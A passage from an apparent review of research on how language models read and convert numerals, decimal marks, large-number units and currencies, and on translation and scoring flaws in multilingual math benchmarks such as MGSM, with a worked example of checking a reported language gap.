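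The marking method is a likely cause. The program looked for an agreed marker before the answer, such as the Arabic for "the final answer". If it found none, it could take the last number in the reply as the answer, which would be wrong if the reply mentioned another number after the right one. Examples in the prompt show the model how to end its reply, so they could raise the score without improving its reading of the digits.

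Alhumud and colleagues emphasize that many accurate models did not use the format they had been shown. Even with examples and reasoning, only 34.12% of replies had a marked answer.

The benchmark has 35 tasks with Eastern digits and 35 with Hindu-Arabic ones, so it could have shown whether models read Eastern digits less well, but the paper doesn't report accuracy by category. The number of models is also unclear, because the paper gives a total of 71 but its counts for each company add up to 89. The safest conclusion is that many models can read everyday numbers in Arabic text almost perfectly when the prompt shows them what kind of answer to give.

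### Decimal marks and digit grouping

In their second experiment, Reddy and colleagues kept the Hindu-Arabic digits and changed only the punctuation. The shares come from the same four collections of text and exclude numerals, such as 125.3, that fit more than one format.

| Format | Where the paper places it | Share | Coefficient | Odds multiplied by | 90% accuracy becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
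| 922,436.38 | North America, United Kingdom, Thailand | 63.33% | 0 | 1 | 90% |
| 922.436,38 | Europe, Latin America | 6.61% | −2.259 | 0.10 | 48% |
| 922 436,38 | France, Switzerland | 10.22% | −1.460 | 0.23 | 68% |
| 922 436.38 | Russia, Ukraine | 8.25% | −0.991 | 0.37 | 77% |
| 922'436,38 | Switzerland, Liechtenstein | 2.08% | −1.278 | 0.28 | 71% |
| 9,22,436.38 | India, Bangladesh | 9.51% | −1.342 | 0.26 | 70% |

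The fourth row has a doubtful label, since Russian and Ukrainian writers normally use a decimal comma.

Models did worst on 922.436,38, which swaps the comma and decimal point used in English. Rarity alone doesn't explain this, because models did better on the format with apostrophes, which is rarer. Reddy and colleagues found that a substantial portion of the digit groups separated by points in training text were things like IP addresses (192.168.100.200, for example). They suggest that models have seen this pattern many times without any calculation. They did not test this, for instance by training a model on text without IP addresses.

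Ambiguity is another possible cause. In English, 4.359 means a little more than four. A model may read 922.436,38 correctly, because its two different marks leave little choice, and still misread the 4.359 that follows. Claude's and GPT-4o's errors in this format were mostly wrong values, not wrong punctuation, which is consistent with misreading. Decimal commas can also be ambiguous. One of the paper's sample problems contains 22 436,447, which means a little over 22,000, but a model could take the comma for a thousands separator and read the number as 22 million.

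Some problems cannot reveal this misreading. The sum 22.436 + 4.359 is written 26.795 whether the points are thousands separators or decimal points, because reading both numbers as a thousand times smaller makes the answer a thousand times smaller too. The quotient of two such numbers is the same under either reading. A researcher can detect the misreading by mixing numbers with and without separators. For 22.436 + 359, a model that reads the point as a thousands separator answers 22.795, and one that reads it as a decimal point answers 381,436 or 381.436.

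Indian grouping puts a comma before the last three digits and then before every two digits to their left, so 9,22,436 is nine lakh, twenty-two thousand, four hundred and thirty-six (a lakh is 100,000). The extra comma raises Claude's token count for one sample sum from 12 to 14. Reddy and colleagues tested the commas but not the words *lakh* and *crore* (ten million), which a Hindi or Indian English speaker would use with this grouping.

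### Showing the model the format

The models did better when Reddy and colleagues accepted an answer in any format than when the answer had to match the question's format. The researchers then tried to help the models match the format with two prompts, one that stated the decimal mark and the separator and one that gave two worked examples.

| Answer wanted | Coefficient | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
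| Any format | 0 | 1 |
| Same format as the question | −0.793 | 0.45 |
| Same format, with the marks stated | −0.075 | 0.93 |
| Same format, with two examples | 1.694 | 5.44 |

The two examples raised accuracy by 20% to 60%. Two examples cannot teach a model to multiply, so much of the earlier failure came from the model not knowing what the marks meant or how to write the answer.

Compared with giving no help on the same task, stating the marks roughly doubled the odds (0.93 against 0.45), and giving two examples multiplied them by about 12. The paper concludes that stating the marks had a negligible effect, but it compares that prompt with the easier task of answering in any format.

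Gemini 2.5 Pro again did much worse than the others whenever the numbers had punctuation. Reddy and colleagues note that it is the only one of the four large models that tokenizes each digit separately, but they don't think this fully explains the result. Qwen3 4B also tokenizes each digit separately, and it had the highest accuracy of the small models.

Translation tests the same skill in running text, because a translator has to change 123,456 into 123.456 for a German reader, who would otherwise read the number as a thousand times too small. Kaye (2026), in *Analysis of Numerical Localisation in LLM Translations*, had five models of up to seven billion parameters translate sentences from European Parliament proceedings, medical documents and news commentary between English and German. An answer earned one point for the right value and one for the right format.

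When translating numbers, the general-purpose Qwen3-4B scored 92.2% into German and 87.9% into English, while three models built for translation scored between 22.0% and 74.0%. Adding the German and English conventions to the prompt raised the average score across all models for dates, times and numbers combined from 50.3% to 53.3%. Kaye calls this gain statistically significant, but it narrowly misses the paper's own threshold unless the prompt also names the countries. The added conventions did not improve the best model's score on numbers alone.

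### Units of ten thousand

Chinese, like Japanese, groups large numbers by ten thousands. Its units are 万 (10,000) and 亿 (100,000,000), so 1000亿 is 100 billion. In *NUMCoT*'s 2024 tests, ChatGPT converted numerals to words with 98.25% accuracy in English and 68% in Chinese. It converted words back to numerals with 100% accuracy in English and 61.25% in Chinese.

Tang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Numerical Translation with Large Language Models*, tested these units in Chinese–English translation using sentences from business documents. They sorted the numbers into ten types, such as decimals, fractions and ratios, and listed every acceptable translation of each number. Nine models did worst on large units, with average pass rates of 81.9% into Chinese and 78.0% into English.

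The second average, into English, rises to about 86% without BLOOMZ-7B, which passed only 11.1% of the time. Models from Chinese developers did better. GLM-4-9B, for example, passed 94.9% and 98.9% of the time, compared with 74.3% and 87.3% for Llama 3.1 8B.

A typical error moves the decimal point. Llama 3.1 8B translated 1000亿 dollars (100 billion) as 10 billion. The largest Llama model, with 405 billion parameters, translated that amount correctly but turned 350 billion into 3.5 trillion in the same sentence. Both errors change a number's size but keep its leading digits, so a reader who doesn't know the original has no way to notice them.

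Stating the conversion rules in the prompt raised Llama 3.1 8B's score for translation into Chinese only slightly, from 74.3% to 76.8%. Extracting the numbers from the translation and converting them with an ordinary program worked best. Kaye tried a similar method for German, and it did worst of all the methods, averaging 26.9%. The tools probably explain the difference. Tang and colleagues used a language model to find the numbers and a program written for Chinese numerals to convert them, while Kaye used fixed text patterns and a date-reading program.

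### Dollars, pounds and kilometres

Units of measurement vary as well as digits and punctuation, and changing the unit requires the model to calculate a new number. In *On Generalization across Measurement Systems*, Bui, Park and colleagues (2025) asked seven open models for known quantities in various units. The questions covered income per person for 148 countries in 112 currencies, food prices using ten different units of weight, and distances between cities in ten units of length.

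Left to choose, the models gave national income in US dollars 80% of the time. They always priced food by the kilogram or the pound, whichever the country used. Bui and colleagues then asked for specific units and scored each answer *p* against the true value *y*:

score = 100 × (1 − average of min(|*p* − *y*| / *y*, 1))

A score of 76 means the answers were off by 24% on average, with errors above 100% counted as 100%. The table compares the models' usual unit with all the others. Large models have at least 70 billion parameters.

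| Quantity and usual unit | Models | Score in the usual unit | Change in other units | Change in other units, explaining first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National income, dollars | Large | 74.7 | −72% | +1% |
| | Small | 53.4 | −77% | −44% |
| Food prices, kilograms | Large | 54.3 | −59% | −8% |
| | Small | 32.4 | −33% | −14% |
| Distances, kilometres | Large | 72.8 | −58% | −4% |
| | Small | 57.0 | −64% | −42% |

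Writing the prompt in the currency's own language didn't remove the drop in scores. Llama 3.3 70B scored 38 points lower for Korean won in a Korean prompt than for dollars.

To give Australia's income in yen, a model has to recall the figure in dollars, recall the exchange rate and multiply. When Bui and colleagues let the models explain before answering, the models began with dollars in 91% of the currency questions. The large models then did about as well as in their usual unit, but the longer answers cost 185% to 302% more. People who use less common currencies would pay more for the same information.

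How a unit is written can also matter. In Sasaki and colleagues' comparisons of lengths and weights, models tended to do better with "centimetre" than with "cm".

### Room to work, and newer models

A sum in Devanagari digits similarly involves converting the digits, adding, and converting back. Reddy and colleagues told their models to give only the answer, without written working or tools, to see the effect of the notation by itself. The results of Bui and colleagues suggest that large models would recover much of the loss if they could write out the conversions, but no one has tested this on the 336 problems.

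Gemini 2.5 Pro is a possible counterexample, since it reasons before it answers and still did worst. It may have reached the limit on output length before answering, which Reddy and colleagues note is how most of the missing answers in the format experiment arose. Anyone repeating the test should therefore set a high limit and report how often each model reaches it.

The exact figures are also in some doubt because of how Reddy and colleagues set the amount of randomness in the models' word choices. They tried four values on 30% of the test problems, so the chosen value suits those problems slightly better than it would suit new ones.

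The four large models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them. No one seems to have published the same test on 2026 models. The penalties may have shrunk, as errors on Li and Sproat's invented number words did between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

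## Translating word problems and scoring the answers

Bare sums such as ४७ + ३६ leave out the sentences in which people usually meet numbers. To test arithmetic in sentences, researchers most often translate a set of English school problems. The calculation stays the same in every language, so a difference in score should come from the language, but it can also come from a bad translation or from the program that marks the answers. Both have badly distorted the results in the best-known set of this kind.

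### MGSM in 2022

That set is MGSM (Multilingual Grade School Math), which *Language Models are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners* (2022) introduced. It consists of the first 250 test problems of GSM8K, in English and ten other languages. Each problem takes two to eight steps to solve. Paid translators, all native speakers with at least two years' experience, translated the problems by hand and signed a declaration that they would not use machine translation. Their agency had another translator check a random sample.

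MGSM's creators restricted the data to Hindu-Arabic digits for consistency, according to a footnote in the paper. This settles the disagreement over the digits between Ni and Reddy and colleagues.

They tested GPT-3 and PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. When PaLM had to answer at once, it solved 18.6% of the problems on average. It did much better when it wrote out its working:

| Language | Share of PaLM's training text | Working in the question's language | Working in English | Question machine-translated into English first |
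|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 78.0% | 62.4% | 62.4% | 62.4% |
| German | 3.5% | 49.2% | 53.6% | 57.2% |
| French | 3.3% | 46.4% | 51.2% | 55.2% |
| Spanish | 2.1% | 56.8% | 58.0% | 60.0% |
| Russian | 0.53% | 48.4% | 55.6% | 59.6% |
| Chinese | 0.40% | 46.8% | 46.0% | 55.6% |
| Japanese | 0.38% | 40.0% | 49.6% | 50.0% |
| Thai | 0.04% | 52.8% | 49.6% | 50.8% |
| Telugu | 0.02% | 45.6% | 46.8% | 49.6% |
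| Bengali | 0.006% | 46.0% | 46.4% | 53.2% |
| Swahili | 0.005% | 35.2% | 44.4% | 51.2% |

PaLM scored much higher in English than in the other languages, but among those others its score depended little on the amount of training text in each language. With the reasoning steps written in the question's language, it averaged 47.9% in the six more common languages and 44.9% in the four rarest.

GPT-3 did far worse in the rare languages, scoring 7.2% against 34.7% in the common ones. This was partly because its prompt had room for six worked examples in English but only one in Thai, Telugu or Bengali, whose scripts the tokenizer split into many more tokens. When Google Translate turned the Telugu questions into English first, GPT-3's score rose from 0.4% to 42.8%, so it could do much of the arithmetic when the questions were in English.

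### Why French came out worse than Swahili

By 2025 the best models solved more than 95% of the English problems but still did worse in every other language. In *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, Peter, Vilar and colleagues at Google tested eleven models and found the largest gaps in unexpected languages. GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English, 95.2% in Swahili and 80.0% in French, and all eleven models did worse in French than in Russian. Since French has far more training text than Swahili, Peter and colleagues began to suspect a problem with the test.

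Some of the translations had changed the problem. In one, a glass costs $5 and every second glass costs 60% of that. Sixteen glasses then cost

8 × $5 + 8 × $3 = $64

The German version gave the lower price to each additional glass, which makes the total

$5 + 15 × $3 = $50

A model that solved the German problem correctly would answer 50, and the program would mark it wrong. Another German translation made an orange cost "5 times less" than a watermelon instead of 5 less. A third asked how many girls were in the girl scouts instead of how many were not.

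The answer key also had errors that affected every language. In one problem, Adrien earned 30% more than Lylah. The correct answer is about $99,077, but the key listed $95,200, which would be right only if Lylah earned 30% less than Adrien. Peter and colleagues changed 22 of the 250 English questions, mostly to remove ambiguities.

### A correct answer with a decimal comma

Peter and colleagues first scored the answers with a widely used program from Kaggle, a data-science website. The prompt asks the model to put its final answer after a word such as *Réponse*. The program discards everything before that word, deletes all commas, takes the last number left and removes any trailing zeros after the decimal point.

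If the answer to a French question about prices is 18 euros and the model writes 18,00, a scoring program that deletes commas gets 1800 and marks the correct answer wrong. If the model writes two thousand as 2.000, the program treats the point as a decimal point and gets 2.

Peter and colleagues wrote a replacement that takes the last run of digits, points, commas and spaces in the reply. It removes a final ",00" or ".00" and then deletes the remaining punctuation. Following the published code of both programs gives these results:

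| The model writes | It means | Kaggle's program gets | The replacement gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 18,00 | 18 | 1800 | 18 |
| 2.000 | 2,000 | 2 | 2000 |
| 2 000 | 2,000 | 000 | 2000 |
| 18,0 | 18 | 180 | 180 |

The replacement still fails on the last row, and it would turn 2,5 into 25. That matters little for MGSM, where every answer is a whole number, but Peter and colleagues warn against using the program on other tasks without changing it.

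Many correct Bengali replies failed because of their Bengali digits, as described earlier.

### How much each correction changed

Peter and colleagues ran every combination of old and new questions with old and new marking. The models were the same throughout.

| Model and language | Original test | New marking only | New questions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, English | 97.6% | 97.6% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
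| GPT-5, French | 80.0% | 90.0% | 88.0% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5, German | 93.6% | 93.6% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B, Bengali | 45.2% | 86.4% | 44.0% | 91.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano, Telugu | 78.8% | 81.2% | 88.0% | 90.0% |
| GPT OSS 20B, Swahili | 75.6% | 76.8% | 79.6% | 81.2% |

The main fault was the translation in German, the scoring in Bengali, and both in French. GPT-5's gap between English and French shrank from 17.6 points to 1.2 points, or three questions.

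The correction method probably made the remaining gaps look somewhat smaller than they are. Whenever most of the strong models failed a translated question, Peter and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro retranslate it, and repeated this or reworded the question until models could solve it. Strong models were therefore almost bound to score near 100% on the corrected set. The method also misses translation errors that don't make most of the strong models fail. One translation had Thursday where the English had Tuesday, but most models worked out the intended day, so Peter and colleagues found the error only by reading the question.

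This objection doesn't apply to the improved scoring, which by itself raised GPT-5's French score by ten points. Anyone who compares the two versions can also see many of the translation errors.

Human translators have since made such errors again. For *Benchmarking Arabic Dialects for Math Problems*, Abo Mokh, Lynn and colleagues (2026) hired professionals to translate the corrected English questions into Modern Standard Arabic (the written standard) and five dialects. Each version had a translator and a reviewer. The team then checked the translations and had to make major changes to 124 of the 250 problems in Modern Standard Arabic and 10 in Saudi Arabic. Most of the errors came from misreading English phrases for mathematical relationships.

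A low correction rate doesn't guarantee a good translation. The Saudi version needed the fewest changes, yet GPT-5.4 scored 85.6% on it, compared with 93.2% on the Jordanian version, where the team corrected 77 problems. The checkers may have missed errors in the Saudi version, though the dialect could also be harder for the model.

### Shillings, riyals and local names

A word problem about Americans paying in dollars keeps those details when it is translated faithfully. In *Bridging the Culture Gap*, Azime, Belay and colleagues (2025) tried to localise problems automatically, starting from a version of MGSM in African languages. The paper mentions 18 languages, but its results table lists 17, including French.

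In one problem, Mandy owes Benedict $100 at 2% interest a month. A language model identifies the names and the currency, and a program replaces them with entries from lists that volunteers compiled, so that in the English text Camari owes Julani 100 shillings. Gemini then translates the altered problem into Swahili, using the original problem and its translation as an example. If the result fails automatic checks, such as one for similarity to the first translation, the program keeps the version with Mandy and Benedict.

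The method is cheap, but it introduces errors. It sometimes mistook an organisation for a person when the organisation's name included a person's name, as in "Dr. Wertz's School". It also keeps the same numbers when it changes the currency, so Camari's debt in the Kenyan version of one problem is worth less than a dollar.

Most of the models did worse on the localised problems, with GPT-4o-mini losing as much as 9%. Azime and colleagues had asked for only the final answer, because models write out their working so differently across languages that it is hard to extract the steps reliably. MGSM's first results showed that models score much lower without working, so the drops may not be the same in ordinary use. Unfamiliar names can't be the whole cause, because GPT-4o-mini did better than on the originals when Azime and colleagues put the local names and currencies into the English problems.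 The rewritten sentences may have been harder to follow than the human translations.

Abo Mokh and colleagues made a similar comparison and had people check the result. They changed names, places, currencies and digits, but kept the digits in Moroccan Arabic, which uses Hindu-Arabic digits (0–9). Average accuracy across eleven models and six varieties of Arabic fell from 65.5% to 63.4%. GPT-5.4's accuracy barely changed, from 89.1% to 89.7%.

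Such averages can hide many changes in individual answers. In three Gemma 4 models, localising changed the outcome for 316 of 3,582 pairs of problems, while average accuracy fell by only 1.2 points, so roughly 180 answers must have gone from right to wrong and 135 from wrong to right. Some of these changes are due to chance, since a model can answer the same question differently on two attempts. But in 13 of 18 combinations of model and dialect, localising changed more outcomes than asking the same question again did.

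### Problems written in the language

Problems originally written in French or Bengali avoid errors from translating English. They can come from school materials. *GSM-Plus-BN* (2026) describes 1,700 problems from Bengali textbooks and exams for grades 6 to 8. Fabbri and colleagues instead had native speakers write new problems, which takes much more work.

Their question about buying a house *en viager* tests factual knowledge as well as arithmetic. The buyer pays €90,000 in 2025 and then €500 a month for as long as the seller lives. The house is worth €150,000 and gains 1% a year. After 13 years the buyer has paid €168,000 for a house worth about €170,700. After 14 years the buyer has paid €174,000 and the house is worth about €172,400, so the purchase has become a bad deal. The seller was born in the year of the sixth Cannes film festival, 1953, and is therefore 72 in 2025 and 86 after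 14 years. A model that dated the festival one year too early would answer 87 even with correct arithmetic.

The scores also can't be compared across languages, because the problems were different in each one. OpenAI's o3-pro, the best model overall with 49%, solved 57.1% of the French mathematics problems, 24.5% of the Spanish ones and 24.4% of the Chinese ones, but the Spanish problems may have been harder. The English versions that Fabbri and colleagues added allow a fair comparison, but only between each language and English.

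### Which models the tests still separate

MGSM no longer separates the strongest models, though it still separates smaller ones. On the corrected set, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025, scored between 98.0% and 100% in all eleven languages. GPT OSS 20B solved 249 of the 250 problems in English and 203 in Swahili. The gap between languages is even wider for very small models. In *Is Continuous CoT Better Suited for Multi-Lingual Reasoning?*, Bashir, Shomali and colleagues (2026) tested a Llama model with about a billion parameters on machine-translated school problems, and it scored 36.0% in English and 7.7% in Urdu.

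GPT-5.4 scored about 90% in Arabic, and part of the shortfall may be due to the test method. Abo Mokh and colleagues relied on people to correct the translations and did not keep rewriting questions until models could solve them. Some of the wrong answers they reviewed followed from another reasonable reading of the problem.

*Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough recent test. The researchers took 100 English templates from GSM-Symbolic, each a school problem with slots for names and numbers, and corrected the faulty ones. Native speakers translated and localised the templates for 14 other languages. A program then filled each template in 20 ways, so a model can't rely on memorised questions. The researchers tested open models, mostly of moderate size, and estimated that one with 32 billion parameters does about as well in Marathi as one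 with 10 billion does in English. The gap between languages with much training text and those with little was smaller for larger models.

Scores fell by 3.14 points on average when the problems were given new numbers. The fall was smallest in English, at 1.7 points, and largest in Russian, at 5.5, although the English estimate is uncertain. If memorised English problems had inflated the English scores, the fall should have been largest in English.

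Researchers disagree about whether changing the numbers in a problem lowers scores more in languages with little training text. *MGSM-Pro* (2026), which tested each of 248 MGSM problems with five sets of numbers, found that it does. Enevoldsen and colleagues found no such pattern. The two studies cover different languages and models, and *MGSM-Pro* includes some languages, such as Twi, that are much rarer in training text than any in the other study.

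### Before concluding that a model is worse at arithmetic in Telugu

Suppose a paper reports that a model solved 245 of MGSM's 250 problems in English and 228 in Telugu. It solved 22 only in English and 5 only in Telugu. The standard test for such pairs, McNemar's, uses only those two counts, *b* and *c*:

(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = (22 − 5)² / (22 + 5) ≈ 10.7

A value above 3.84 would arise by chance less than 5% of the time, so the gap looks real.

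The reader should then look at the 22 wrong Telugu replies, because some may contain the right number in a form that the marking program missed. In Enevoldsen and colleagues' test, the share of replies in the requested format ranged from 94.5% in German to 77.1% in Marathi, and its program marked the rest wrong. Suppose 6 of the 22 Telugu replies do contain the right number.

The next check is whether other strong models also solve these questions in English but fail them in Telugu. If they do, someone who knows both languages should compare the two versions. Suppose this turns up 8 mistranslations. That leaves 8 problems solved only in English against 5 solved only in Telugu, and McNemar's test gives 9/13, or about 0.7, which is no evidence of a gap. The 5 problems solved only in Telugu need the same scrutiny, because otherwise the corrections can only shrink the gap.

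Human scores also help us interpret model scores. On one set of Bengali number problems that *GSM-Plus-BN* describes, people scored 98.05% and the best model averaged 79.63%. Faulty questions can't explain much of this gap, because people answered almost all the questions correctly.

If a gap remains after these checks, the next question is whether the researchers repeated the test with new numbers and had the model answer each question more than once. With 100 templates, Enevoldsen and colleagues estimated the standard error of one model's score in one language at 2.29 points. Halving that error would take 400 templates.

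Finally, the model should be tested on just the calculations from the problems it still fails in Telugu. If it solves 8 × 5 + 8 × 3 but not the problem about the glasses, its difficulty is with the Telugu sentence, not the arithmetic.
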